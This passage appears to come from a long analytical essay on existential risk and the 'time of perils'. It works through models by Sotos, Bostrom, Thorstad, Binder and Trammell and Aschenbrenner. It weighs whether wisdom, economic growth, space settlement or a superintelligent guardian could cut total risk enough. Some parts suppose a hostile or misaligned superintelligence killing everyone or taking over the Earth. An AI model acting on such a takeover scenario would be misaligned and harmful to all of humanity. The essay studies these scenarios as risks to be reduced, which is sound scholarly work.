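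He gives each capable person a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilization each year, which accounts for both willingness and success. By "ending" he means human extinction or a profound loss of technological capacity. The first two rows of the table use his illustrative numbers of molecular biologists who know how to end civilization. The third uses his count of about 180,000 people who published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. The last column follows from his formula and his figure of a 5 percent chance each year that an extremely murderous superintelligence would end civilization.

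| People able to end civilization | Median remaining life of civilization | Loss from one more actor like them | Median life with a very hostile superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | under 7 hours | 9 years |
| 180,000 | just under 4 years | about 11 minutes | 3 years |

If the superintelligence is no more dangerous than one biologist, the loss shrinks with the square of the number of capable people and is trivial in every row. Existing risk also limits how much risk a superintelligence can add. If capable humans already had a 99 percent chance of ending civilization within twenty years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point.

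The last column is much less favorable to the paper's title. In a world with 3,000 capable people, the very hostile superintelligence cuts the median from 231 years to 13. Sotos accepts that this adds as much risk as 50,000 more such people, but replies that a world with 50,000 of them is both nearer and more probable than software that would try to kill everyone. His conclusion therefore depends on how many people can end civilization, which he does not know. Being able to publish on genetic techniques is far from being able to end civilization. If 180,000 people had been able to do so since 2015, each with a one-in-a-million chance a year, civilization would have had only about a one in six chance of reaching 2025. Its survival suggests that the true number is much smaller or that the chance per person is lower, though Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low. At one in a million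 per person, Toby Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 0.034 percent a year, corresponds to about 340 capable people.

The calculation also includes superintelligence only as a threat. A superintelligent guardian that stopped 99 percent of otherwise successful attacks would raise the median for the world with 3,000 capable people from 231 years to about 23,000. Any other measure that cut the risk a hundredfold would raise it by the same amount. Sotos dismisses creating a benevolent superintelligence for protection as a literal *deus ex machina*, and thinks it is more sensible to reduce the number of people who can cause a catastrophe and the chance that any of them will. The more dangerous the spread of biotechnology is, the stronger the case for protection that effective, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer a guardian to secure laboratories.

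### Whether inventors draw blindly

Bostrom's hypothesis begins "if technological development continues". In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that this condition is ambiguous, so the conclusion does not strictly follow even if Bostrom's other assumptions are true. Development could continue more or less at random, as in the urn model, or people could steer it. All three features of the semi-anarchic condition concern what people do with a technology after it has been invented. Ćirković would rather identify the dangerous technologies, the urn's black balls, in advance and avoid inventing them.

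To do so, Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games that show which inventions lead to which others. He compares the mapmaker to a mechanic who can repair a car without knowing each of its thousands of parts because he knows how groups of parts work together. He argues that technology should be easier to map than art or abstract science because engineers develop it in explainable steps, usually from neighboring technologies. Engineers can even study machines that nobody can build yet by asking what known physics would permit.

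Bostrom anticipates part of this objection. He allows that the balls might have textures that hint at their color, and that strings might tie some balls together, so that drawing one drags out others. He also favors slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. The objection therefore narrows the hypothesis to development that nobody steers well enough, which is probably close to what he meant.

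A map would not stop anyone from pursuing the technologies it marks as dangerous, either. If a forbidden technology would give a military advantage, keeping states from developing it takes the kind of governance that the semi-anarchic condition lacks by definition. Publishing the map could even help an attacker. Nielsen compares certain dangerous ideas to demons that people summon by saying their names, and thinks that early warnings about AI inspired some of the founders of today's leading AI companies.

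The largest doubt is whether such a map is possible. Ćirković concedes that the task may look too complex, but he recalls that experts have wrongly declared many things impossible and puts the burden of proof on the skeptics. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, said nobody would ever learn what stars are made of. This argument seems too quick, because people had no deadline for learning the composition of the stars, whereas a map of dangerous technologies has to be ready before someone stumbles on one of them.

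### Whether the willing few are a fixed group

Ćirković also objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people. Its membership changes, and the useful question is what turns someone into a member. His answer is partly totalitarianism. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. A fictional character is not evidence of how often this happens, and he offers no numbers. But the mechanism is plausible, and it implies that an oppressive guardian, human or artificial, could increase the number of people who want to destroy the world it protects.

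Bostrom thinks shrinking the residual would do little good. He estimates that halving it might reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent. An example shows how the reduction could be so small. Suppose 8,000 people would each carry out one attack, and devastating civilization would take between one and 8,000 attacks, with each doubling in that range (one to two, two to four, and so on) equally likely. Cutting the group to 4,000 saves civilization only if it would take more than 4,000 attacks to devastate it. That is the last of about thirteen doublings, so the chance is about 8 percent.

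This is compatible with the expected-attempts calculation, in which half as many willing people means half the yearly risk, because Bostrom is estimating whether devastation ever happens, while the yearly risk determines how soon. If one success is enough, halving the willing fraction in the example with 30,000 capable people would raise the median time to devastation from 231 to 462 years. That delay might be long enough to find a permanent defense, but it does not make the world safe on its own.

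### Whether protection keeps pace

Inventors also draw antidotes from the urn. Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, uses this to argue for faster progress. Against engineered diseases, for example, people could develop cheaper vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems. If every dangerous technology has at least one antidote, the only danger is that the technology arrives before its antidote, and drawing more balls at once makes that less likely. If the urn holds just one black ball and its antidote, someone who draws one ball at a time gets the black one first half the time, while someone who draws both together is never without protection.

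Faster research might also help. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives 20 years before its antidote and carries a 3 percent risk of catastrophe each year until then. The chance of getting through the gap is 54 percent. If all research went twice as fast, the gap would shrink to 10 years and the chance would rise to 74 percent.

Discovering an antidote does not protect anyone until people have built it and put it to use. Suppose 10 of those 20 years go into research and 10 into building factories and distributing the product. Doubling the speed of research then cuts the gap only to 15 years, which gives a 63 percent chance. Even if development and use start at the same time for both technologies, the attacker may be ready sooner, since one attack in one place can be enough while a defense may have to work everywhere. Sotos makes the related point that microbes can spread widely before anyone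 has produced a countermeasure. Defining an antidote as something cheap and powerful enough to cancel the danger immediately would make the argument work, but only by assuming the protection that the argument needs to establish.

A deeper disagreement is whether every danger has an antidote. Tabarrok assumes that a civilization with all possible technologies would be safe. He thinks beneficial technologies so outnumber ruinous ones that each ruinous one almost certainly has a remedy. But millions of useful inventions may include none that stops a particular disease. Bostrom leaves open the possibility that destruction keeps its advantage over defense even at technological maturity, when people have developed nearly all the technologies they ever could. The time of perils could end without a guardian if Tabarrok is right about the antidotes, but if he is wrong, accelerating progress brings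 a permanent vulnerability closer.

### Whether anyone could test the hypothesis

Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which is that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He sees a continuum of positions between this and the vulnerable world hypothesis, so the two are not exact negations. He used to assume that the world was friendly, and thinks many technology enthusiasts still assume this without having argued for it.

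Nielsen does not think the hypothesis can be tested empirically in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies in all their combinations, which nobody can survey. The obvious experiment would be to invent a cheap way to destroy civilization, but even that disaster would not show that it had been nearly inevitable. People can only judge how plausible the hypothesis is, and Nielsen suspects that their judgments depend heavily on their training, since a security expert, unlike an economist, has spent a career watching defenses fail.

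Nielsen accepts that the absence of accidental destruction so far is some evidence for a friendly world, but he points out that chance events cover only a tiny part of what is possible, whereas someone who understands the subject can search directly for the dangerous part. He imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium, each grain covered by a thin inert layer. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never see one. Once they had learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, however, they could set their deserts alight. Until then they would have a perfect safety record, but they could not infer from it that their planet was safe. Nielsen has done only basic checks of the chemistry.

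The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is skeptical that technology is moving the world toward anything like easy nukes, and warns of the downsides of relying too much on governance. The nuclear record gives him some support. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. Biotechnology may be different, because it needs no heavy industry and its tools have many peaceful users, but more biologists does not necessarily mean more people who could end civilization. People can at least observe the trend in how much skill and money it takes to kill millions. If both fall steadily while defenses stay the same, the Type-1 danger is growing whether or not the urn holds a black ball.

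## Setting the standard for an end to the danger

Any proposed way out of the time of perils needs a numerical standard to meet. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*) contains the mathematics for setting one, although he wrote it for another purpose. Many people who think existential risk is high also think that reducing it is astronomically valuable, far more valuable than fighting poverty or disease. Thorstad tries to show that the first belief undermines the second unless the danger ends soon.

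### A world that stays dangerous

Thorstad starts with a world in which the danger never ends. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1 percent it is worth 999.

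Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. If humanity survives, it gains this century and everything that follows, worth v/r on average. Multiplying the two gives fv, which does not depend on r. A 10 percent cut is therefore worth a tenth of a century's value whether the risk is 20 percent or 0.1 percent. A higher risk makes the cut more likely to save humanity, but it also shortens the future humanity can expect afterward, and the two effects cancel.

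The pessimist's case for reducing risk is even weaker when the cut is measured in percentage points. Lowering the risk from 20 to 19 percent is worth a twentieth of a century, while lowering it from 2 to 1 percent is worth half a century. Thorstad also considers the case where the value of each century grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one. Even then, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, is worth only half a century.

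A permanent reduction helps more, though less than one might think, because a world ten times safer than the pessimist's would still be dangerous. If people cut the risk in every century by 90 percent, from 20 percent to 2 percent, the expected future grows from four centuries to 49, which is about as long as writing has existed.

### Adding an end to the danger

Thorstad's second model is the time of perils itself: N centuries at risk r, then the post-peril risk r_l for good. By the same formula as before, the safe future is worth V_safe = v(1 − r_l)/r_l to anyone who reaches it. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f becomes

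fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V_safe

The first term is the gain during the perilous centuries, which is always less than a fraction f of one century. The second term is the gain from reaching safety. The cut adds f × r to the chance of surviving this century, and humanity must then survive the other N − 1 perilous centuries before the safe future begins.

Only the second term can be large. For it to be large, the perilous period must be short, because each additional century at 20 percent risk shrinks the term by a fifth. The post-peril risk must also be very low, because V_safe is roughly v divided by that risk. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of human life, for a 10 percent cut in this century's risk when r is 20 percent.

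| Post-peril risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

In the text of his draft, Thorstad gives a figure of 160 centuries for a post-peril risk of 0.1 percent, but his formula and table both give 16 centuries. A figure of 160 would require a risk ten times lower.

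A tenfold drop in post-peril risk makes up for about ten more centuries of peril. If the peril lasts fifty centuries, no reduction in the table is large enough to compensate, because humanity would almost certainly not survive to see the safe period. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The person at risk for a weekend has a 64 percent chance of a long life afterwards and good reason to spend heavily on protection. The person at risk for a year will almost certainly die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

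If the danger is temporary, a high present risk no longer counts against the value of reducing it. With two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1 percent, cutting the present risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if that risk is 20 percent, but only about two if it is 2 percent. This is why pessimists about present risk rely so heavily on the time of perils hypothesis.

### How large a cut is enough

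Thorstad does not say how low risk must fall for the danger to count as over. A level of 0.1 percent per century seems a reasonable choice, because the expected future is then about 100,000 years. If risk falls only to 1 percent per century, even a short time of perils adds little to the value of reducing risk.

Reducing the risk from Toby Ord's estimate of one in six per century to one in a thousand means cutting the yearly risk from about 0.18 percent to 0.001 percent, or roughly 180-fold. A protector would have to prevent 179 of every 180 catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The size of the cut depends heavily on the starting estimate.

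| Starting estimate | Yearly risk | Cut needed to reach one in a thousand a century |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe, all causes | 0.18 percent | about 180-fold |
| Ord, without AI | 0.08 percent | about 80-fold |
| Tournament experts, extinction without AI | 0.04 percent | about 40-fold |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction without AI | 0.008 percent | about 8-fold |

A way out that has to deal with every danger, including misaligned AI, must cut the risk 180-fold. A world that reliably refrained from building superintelligence would need only an 80-fold cut in the remaining risk. On the superforecasters' figures the standard is easy to meet, but only because the risk is low to begin with. Ord's estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, so the 180-fold figure could be anywhere between about 60 and 700. The test can therefore rule out a measure that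 halves the risk, but it cannot distinguish a hundredfold cut from a two-hundredfold one.

The standard also applies to total risk, which makes it stricter than it first appears. On Ord's figures, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage would each use up the whole allowance on its own. A world that had eliminated rogue AI, engineered pandemics and every speculative danger would therefore still face about three times the allowed risk. A perfect defense against engineered pandemics would by itself remove less than half of the non-AI risk Ord estimates. No specialized defense can meet the standard alone, and a superintelligent guardian would presumably deal with several dangers at once, so it is only fair to judge specialized defenses in combination.

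How long the risk stays low matters as much as how far it falls. Suppose the post-peril risk of 0.1 percent lasts 10,000 years, after which the old 20 percent returns. The 10 percent cut that was worth 16 centuries is then worth only 1.6, even though 10,000 years is longer than any state or religion has lasted. To end the danger in Thorstad's sense, a way out has to lower the total risk about 180-fold within a few centuries and keep it there for something like 100,000 years. That standard would be extremely hard to meet, equally so for human institutions and for a machine.

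### Whether a small chance of safety is enough

Nobody can show today that any measure will pass this test, but the main reply to Thorstad is that nobody has to. The forum post *x risk agnosticism* grants that humanity may face high risk until it destroys itself, but considers this far from certain and concludes that people should spread their belief over several possibilities, including a time of perils followed by lasting safety. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* likewise argues for giving non-trivial credence to a future with practically no risk of extinction, partly because very advanced AI might bring it about.

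In a permanently dangerous world, the 10 percent cut is worth a tenth of a century. In a world with two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1 percent, it is worth 16 centuries. Someone who is 99 percent sure of the first world and gives the second a 1 percent chance should value the cut at about 0.26 centuries, more than twice as much as someone who rules out the second. So the reply is correct about expected value. Thorstad sets out to show that the arguments for a time of perils are inconclusive, but showing this would not make the probability of such a time negligible.

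But a quarter of a century is not astronomical. The value becomes very large only if the same 1 percent credence is in a far safer future. If the post-peril risk were one in a hundred million per century, the cut would be worth about 16,000 centuries even at 1 percent credence. Almost all of that value depends on the claim that risk will fall to a minute level and never rise again, which has the least evidence behind it. A 1 percent chance that the world will be safer for a few hundred years adds very little.

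*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a different argument that doesn't require a sudden drop in risk. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving a billion years. Even a constant yearly risk might be well below the 0.1 percent that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed, since another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If 0.1 and 0.01 percent are equally likely, the expected future is 5,500 years, compared with 1,000 if the rate is certainly 0.1 percent. This is a good reason not to treat one pessimistic figure as settled. But 0.01 percent a year is still ten times too high to pass the test, and if the risk has been low all along, there is no time of perils to end.

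None of these replies helps much with Torres's claim that only a superintelligence could end the danger. They can justify spending money on protection when success is unlikely, but they do not show which protection would work. The 1 percent chance of success could come from treaties and vaccines as easily as from a superintelligent guardian.

### Constant risk and falling risk

In Thorstad's model, the risk drops once, to a level above zero, and stays there. A constant risk like this makes ruin certain eventually, so even a successful exit from the time of perils only delays it. If the risk is one in a thousand per century, humanity has a 37 percent chance of lasting 100,000 years.

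Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough. If H is the sum of all future yearly risks, and each of them is small, the chance of surviving them all is about e^(−H). Suppose the risk is 0.2 percent a year now and halves every 50 years. Then H is 0.002 × 50/ln 2, or 0.144, and humanity has about an 87 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. The yearly risk would fall to the equivalent of one in a thousand per century after about 380 years. Carl Shulman expects roughly this kind of decline, with yearly risk approaching zero within a few centuries.

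The chance of survival depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. If the same risk halves only every 500 years, H rises to 1.44 and the chance of indefinite survival drops to 24 percent. A risk that falls forever can still make eventual ruin certain. Suppose it is half its present level after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150 and so on. The sum of the yearly risks then grows without limit, so humanity is sure to perish eventually, although it would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years.

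### When to build a superintelligence

The conclusions of Damon Binder's deployment model depend on whether risk has a floor. In the model, humanity faces a background risk of extinction and can launch a superintelligence at any time. Humanity wins, meaning it achieves its full potential, if the system is aligned, and dies out otherwise. The chance of winning is the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by the chance that the system is aligned at that time.

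Under the rule given earlier, it is better to wait as long as the gain from safety work exceeds the loss from background risk. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk of misalignment every year, and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. It is then best to launch when the risk of misalignment has fallen to about 1 percent. Getting there from 50 percent takes almost forty years. Under the same rule, a government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war would launch when the risk of misalignment was about 9 percent. Binder points out that such actors would accept more risk than is best for humanity as a whole.

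Binder also concludes that if the background risk never falls below some floor, humanity should eventually launch the system, however dangerous it is. The logic is sound, since never launching means certain ruin and any gamble is better than that, but the wait can be very long. If a system built today had a 50 percent chance of being aligned, waiting could be worthwhile only if humanity had at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the wait. That limits the wait to about 700 years if the floor is 0.1 percent a year, and to about 69,000 years if it is 0.001 percent.

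Without a floor on the risk, the conclusion no longer follows. In the world where risk halves every 50 years, people who never build a superintelligence have an 87 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Launching one today would improve their odds only if its chance of being aligned were above 87 percent. After 200 years the required chance would be 99 percent, because most of the danger would have passed.

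Binder's scoring rules out this comparison because it counts a humanity that lives on safely without an aligned superintelligence as a failure. That may be a fair simplification for someone who wants to know when to launch. But it makes the model useless as evidence for Torres, because the floor and the scoring together assume what Torres has to prove, that the danger will not fade and that nothing but superintelligence can end it.

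### What the surgery is meant to cure

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the source of the surgery analogy, addresses the same choice from the standpoint of people now alive. The condition that "will otherwise prove fatal" is fatal to those people, though the phrase is easily misread as a claim about the fate of civilization. In a note at the top of the forum version, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyze which timing would minimize existential risk, but left that out because the text was already so long and may never write it.

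But the condition is mostly ordinary death, which is far more likely in any given year than the end of civilization. The 40 remaining years of life that Bostrom assumes imply a 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying, about thirty times Ord's 0.08 percent yearly existential risk without AI. That 2.5 percent is high in the short run even for ordinary death, because Bostrom's model spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people die late in life. The 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year.

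The best time to launch a superintelligence depends on whether the goal is to help people escape old age or to help humanity survive. Suppose a system now has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and research lowers that chance by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's basic model, which uses a 2.5 percent annual risk of death for individuals, the best choice is to wait eight months and launch at a risk of about 19 percent. Replacing the 2.5 percent with a 0.08 percent annual risk to humanity's survival, and assuming that success removes the danger completely, gives a wait of about 31 years and a launch risk of under 1 percent.

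Häggström objects to the choice of standpoint, arguing that many people care about future generations and that a calculation of their own expected well-being leaves this preference out. He also says the paper never mentions consent, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under criticism. The bold claim would be that the world should move fast, and the modest one that this is merely what follows from one moral view.

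The accusation seems too harsh, since Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle and writes in the comments that he would not argue that this standpoint is the correct one. The objection about future generations is much harder to answer. One commenter on the forum version observes that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have risked everything for a very slim chance of immortality. If they had done so, probably nobody would be alive today.

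## Testing wisdom, economic growth and space settlement

By Toby Ord's figures, ending the time of perils means cutting total risk about 180-fold and keeping it down. Some people hope humanity will do this by growing wiser or settling other planets, and some economists think it will grow rich enough to pay for its safety. Thorstad argues against all three. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), an early version of his critique, called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". *High risk, low reward* concludes only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. The weaker verdict is easier to defend, and the growth argument in particular has improved in response to his criticism.

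### Growing wiser

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord agrees, and treats humanity as a single agent, still in its infancy, that could acquire "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity. Humanity as a whole could become more patient even if the average person did not, much as a company can plan further ahead than most of its employees. Thorstad's main complaint is that neither writer explains why a dramatic rise in wisdom is likely, or how it would quickly reduce the risk. So he tries to work out what particular virtues could achieve.

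A country with 5 percent of the world's people suffers about 5 percent of the loss in a global catastrophe. If it cares only about its own citizens, it treats the catastrophe as a twentieth as bad as it is. Uniting all countries would correct this, but Thorstad points out that it would make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to whoever decides. (He says many countries have at least 5 percent of the world's population. Only India and China do, but the United States, with about 4 percent, gives a similar figure.)

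Weighing a loss twenty times as heavily need not cut its risk to a twentieth, either. Suppose each doubling of the safety budget halves the risk. Each further cut then costs more than the last, so a government that weighs the loss twenty times as heavily will spend only about 4.5 times as much, and the risk will fall about 4.5-fold. For a 180-fold cut, it would have to weigh the loss more than 30,000 times as heavily.

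The best reply is that unity would remove the fear of conquest as well as enlarge the group a government cares about. Carl Shulman, in a comment on the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, points out that this fear can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. A united world could drop programs that no single country dares to give up. That is a good argument for a world order that can settle security disputes, but it has little to do with people becoming wiser.

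Patience faces a similar difficulty. Governments can appoint commissioners for future generations or convene citizens' assemblies to represent them, and Thorstad accepts that such reforms help, for example with climate policy. But he doubts that a mostly impatient public would make great sacrifices for people in the far future, or tolerate a government much more patient than the average voter. The public may not need to do either, since an existential catastrophe would usually kill the people alive at the time, which gives them reason to pay for protection for their own sake.

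### Growing rich enough to buy safety

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, built a model in which impatient people who care only about their own lives still bring the risk down as they get richer. The economy has a consumption sector and a safety sector. Safety goods include pollution control, secure laboratories and treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. In each sector, workers produce the goods and scientists produce ideas that make the workers more productive:

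C = A^α × L_C and H = B^α × L_H

C is the output of consumer goods and H the output of safety goods. A and B are the stocks of ideas in the two sectors, L_C and L_H are the numbers of workers, and α sets how strongly ideas raise output. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then

risk = δ·C^ε·H^(−β)

where δ is a constant. A 1 percent rise in consumption raises the risk by about ε percent, and a 1 percent rise in safety goods lowers it by about β percent. If both outputs double, the risk is multiplied by 2^(ε − β), so Aschenbrenner treats ε − β as a measure of how fragile the world is.

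If society always devotes the same share of its people to safety, both sectors grow at the same rate. Growth then steadily lowers the risk if β is larger than ε and raises it if ε is larger. For example, if ε − β is 0.1 and total output grows 3 percent a year, the risk would double about every 230 years.

But people have reason to change the share as they get richer, because each addition to their consumption is worth less to them than the one before, while death would still take away everything they enjoy. In the model, a number γ sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. Suppose γ is 2 and life is only just worth living at a consumption level of 1. A further year of life is then worth one year's consumption to someone at a level of 2, nine years' consumption at 10, and 99 years' consumption at 100. Richer people will therefore give up a larger share of their income to avoid a given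 risk of death, even if they care nothing for future generations.

When ε is moderately larger than β, these choices can make the risk rise and then fall. At first, consumption grows while people spend little on safety. Later, they move more and more workers and scientists into the safety sector, safety goods outgrow consumer goods, and the risk falls exponentially toward zero. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve and have proposed a similar one for pollution. But if ε is much larger than β and research has rapidly diminishing returns, a catastrophe eventually comes however much people spend on safety.

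The evidence that real societies behave this way is mixed. Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, thinks the predicted shift from growth toward safety seems consistent with data. But Thorstad notes wide agreement that the pollution curve will not turn down fast enough to prevent serious environmental harm, though it may prevent the most extreme warming.

### Putting the blame on technology

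Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but thinks it is wrong to treat consumption as the main source of risk. Consumption drives climate change, but most of the risk that worries pessimists comes from engineered pathogens and AI, which depend on what people know how to make rather than on how much they buy. One can't simply replace "consumption" with "technology" in the formula. In the model, technology is an input to production and consumption is an output, so a proof about one may not hold for the other.

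Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model to make technology the source of danger. A now stands for the overall level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. They consume a fraction x of that maximum and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky methods. With a and b as the two exponents, the yearly risk is

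risk = δ·A^a·x^b

Better technology always raises the risk if x stays the same, and people can lower the risk by lowering x. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in a footnote that they believe this model is robust to Thorstad's criticism, and they seem to be right as far as the source of the danger is concerned.

The risk still follows an inverted U after this change. While people are poor, safety is not worth paying for, so x stays at 1 and the risk rises with technology. Once safety is worth paying for, x starts to fall. Humanity then has a chance of never destroying itself only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is exactly 1, the risk declines too slowly for its sum over all future years to be finite, and if γ is less than 1, the risk levels off above zero.

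In their worked example, a is 1, b is 2, γ is 1.5, technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the present risk is 0.1 percent a year. With these values, the risk peaks around 2050 at nearly 0.2 percent a year, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of never destroying itself.

That is encouraging, but in the long run the risk falls by only 0.4 percent a year, which halves it about every 170 years. It would reach one in a thousand per century roughly 1,200 years after the peak, far later than the few centuries Thorstad's test allows. Three centuries after the peak, people would also be giving up more than 97 percent of the consumption their technology made possible, though they would still consume about ten times as much as at the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values to make their graph clear, so these dates are not forecasts. With γ at 2, the risk would halve about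 every 100 years.

### Whether there is enough safety to buy

Thorstad's next objection is that money and labor may not be able to produce safety, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. In his asteroid example, more workers with today's tools could stockpile food, but full protection would require a way to deflect large asteroids. Ord and other pessimists think research into deflection would be a bad idea, because people are more likely to use the technology to send an asteroid toward the Earth than away from it. Asteroids contribute almost nothing to Ord's total risk estimate, but the same worry applies to laboratories that create dangerous viruses to develop vaccines against them, and even more to a superintelligent guardian, which might kill everyone.

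The revised model doesn't really resolve this. It can include a dangerous safety technology in the overall effect of A, but it also assumes that b is greater than a. People could then always lower the risk without consuming less than they do now, by putting all their gains from new technology into safety. If the assumption is false, a catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner need the assumption to show that survival is possible, but it is close to what Thorstad doubts. It would hold for pandemics if filters, sensors and vaccines could keep up with new pathogens, but no growth model can show whether they will.

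### Who would pay

The most serious objection is that both models assume society divides its resources optimally, as if one planner chose for everyone. Safety from extinction is a global public good, so a country that pays for it gets only part of the benefit and would rather let others pay. Short election cycles and ordinary biases make this underspending worse.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their result weakens or reverses if policy is bad enough. They cite an argument by Shulman and Elliott Thornley that present policy is far from optimal, even on conventional assumptions about how much the future matters.

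Suppose that in the worked example each government counts only a twentieth of what humanity would lose. By the model's formulas, governments would start paying for safety about 110 years later, when the yearly risk had reached about 1.6 percent. Humanity's chance of never destroying itself would be about 2 percent instead of 65. A factor of twenty may be too small to end the danger by itself, as Thorstad says, but in this example it largely determines whether wealth can end it.

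Whether faster growth helps also depends on how good policy is. If policy is optimal, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival in the worked example by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity spends less time in the dangerous stage. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe a world in which safety policy improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of technology. In that world, speeding up technology can turn a finite total risk into an infinite one, which makes ruin certain.

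Later work has not removed the difficulty. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* argues that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high, partly because a world that stops developing is stuck with the dangerous technology it already has. The argument still relies on a planner who will pay more for safety as wealth grows. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) restates the inverted U but adds that something, such as a lack of coordination, might prevent it.

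Growth is therefore a real but incomplete challenge to Torres's claim that only a superintelligence can end the danger. It gives people a motive to end the danger without requiring them to become unusually virtuous. But the model assumes a planner who sets safety policy for the whole world, and such a planner looks a lot like a singleton. The model wouldn't support Torres in replying that only a superintelligence could fill this role, since a treaty that made each country pay its share would do the same job.

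### Spreading to other worlds

A species living on many planets might survive a disaster that would wipe it out if it lived on only one. Ćirković even argues that colonizing space is the only viable way for humanity to survive in the long term. This contradicts Torres, who argues that a different solution is the only one.

Settling more worlds greatly reduces the risk of losing them all if disasters strike each world independently. Suppose each settled world has a 20 percent chance of perishing in a given century. The chance that two worlds both perish in that century is 4 percent, and for five worlds it is 0.03 percent. But if a tenth of the danger comes from threats that would strike every world at once, the risk of losing them all cannot fall below 2 percent a century, however many worlds people settle.

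Thorstad objects that settlements give independent protection mainly against the smaller dangers. An asteroid or supervolcano is very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession, but natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's total. Even if settlements also removed every existential risk from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, that total would fall by less than 2 percent, and engineered pandemics and misaligned AI would remain. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a machine able to take over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists", or that scientists who had killed everyone on Earth could not get their pathogen to another planet.

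He probably dismisses too quickly the protection a Mars colony would have against pathogens. The trip takes months, longer than most infections stay hidden, so it would act as a quarantine against an accidental outbreak. It would not stop an attacker who shipped sealed samples, or hostile software, which could reach Mars by radio in minutes. And a colony that depended on supplies from Earth would die soon after they stopped.

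Distance would protect people better if they settled around other stars. Ćirković points out that if nothing can travel faster than light, a civilization spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a catastrophe approaching from another system. Some threats might still cross such distances. Thorstad replies that settling other stars will take many millennia. At a risk of 20 percent a century, humanity would have about a 1 percent chance of lasting even two thousand years. With Ord's estimates for risks other than AI, the chance of lasting that long would be about 20 percent. Space settlement could help a civilization that is already fairly safe stay that way, but it would probably come too late to end the time of perils.

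Space settlement might even increase existential risk. Thorstad mentions, without pursuing the point, that some writers, including Torres, expect it to do so, for example by contributing to military conflict.

### The argument Thorstad leaves out

The one large gap in Thorstad's case against the time of perils is that it leaves out AI. In a footnote, he sets AI aside as too large a question for one paper, citing Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the idea that AI might place civilization under a single entity able to manage existential risks. The omission is reasonable in a paper about the value of reducing risk, but it means Thorstad never tests the solution Torres proposes.

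His objections to the other three don't directly apply to a guardian with power over the whole world, because it would not have to wait for voters to become patient, for governments to share the cost or for ships to reach other stars. It might still fail for different reasons.

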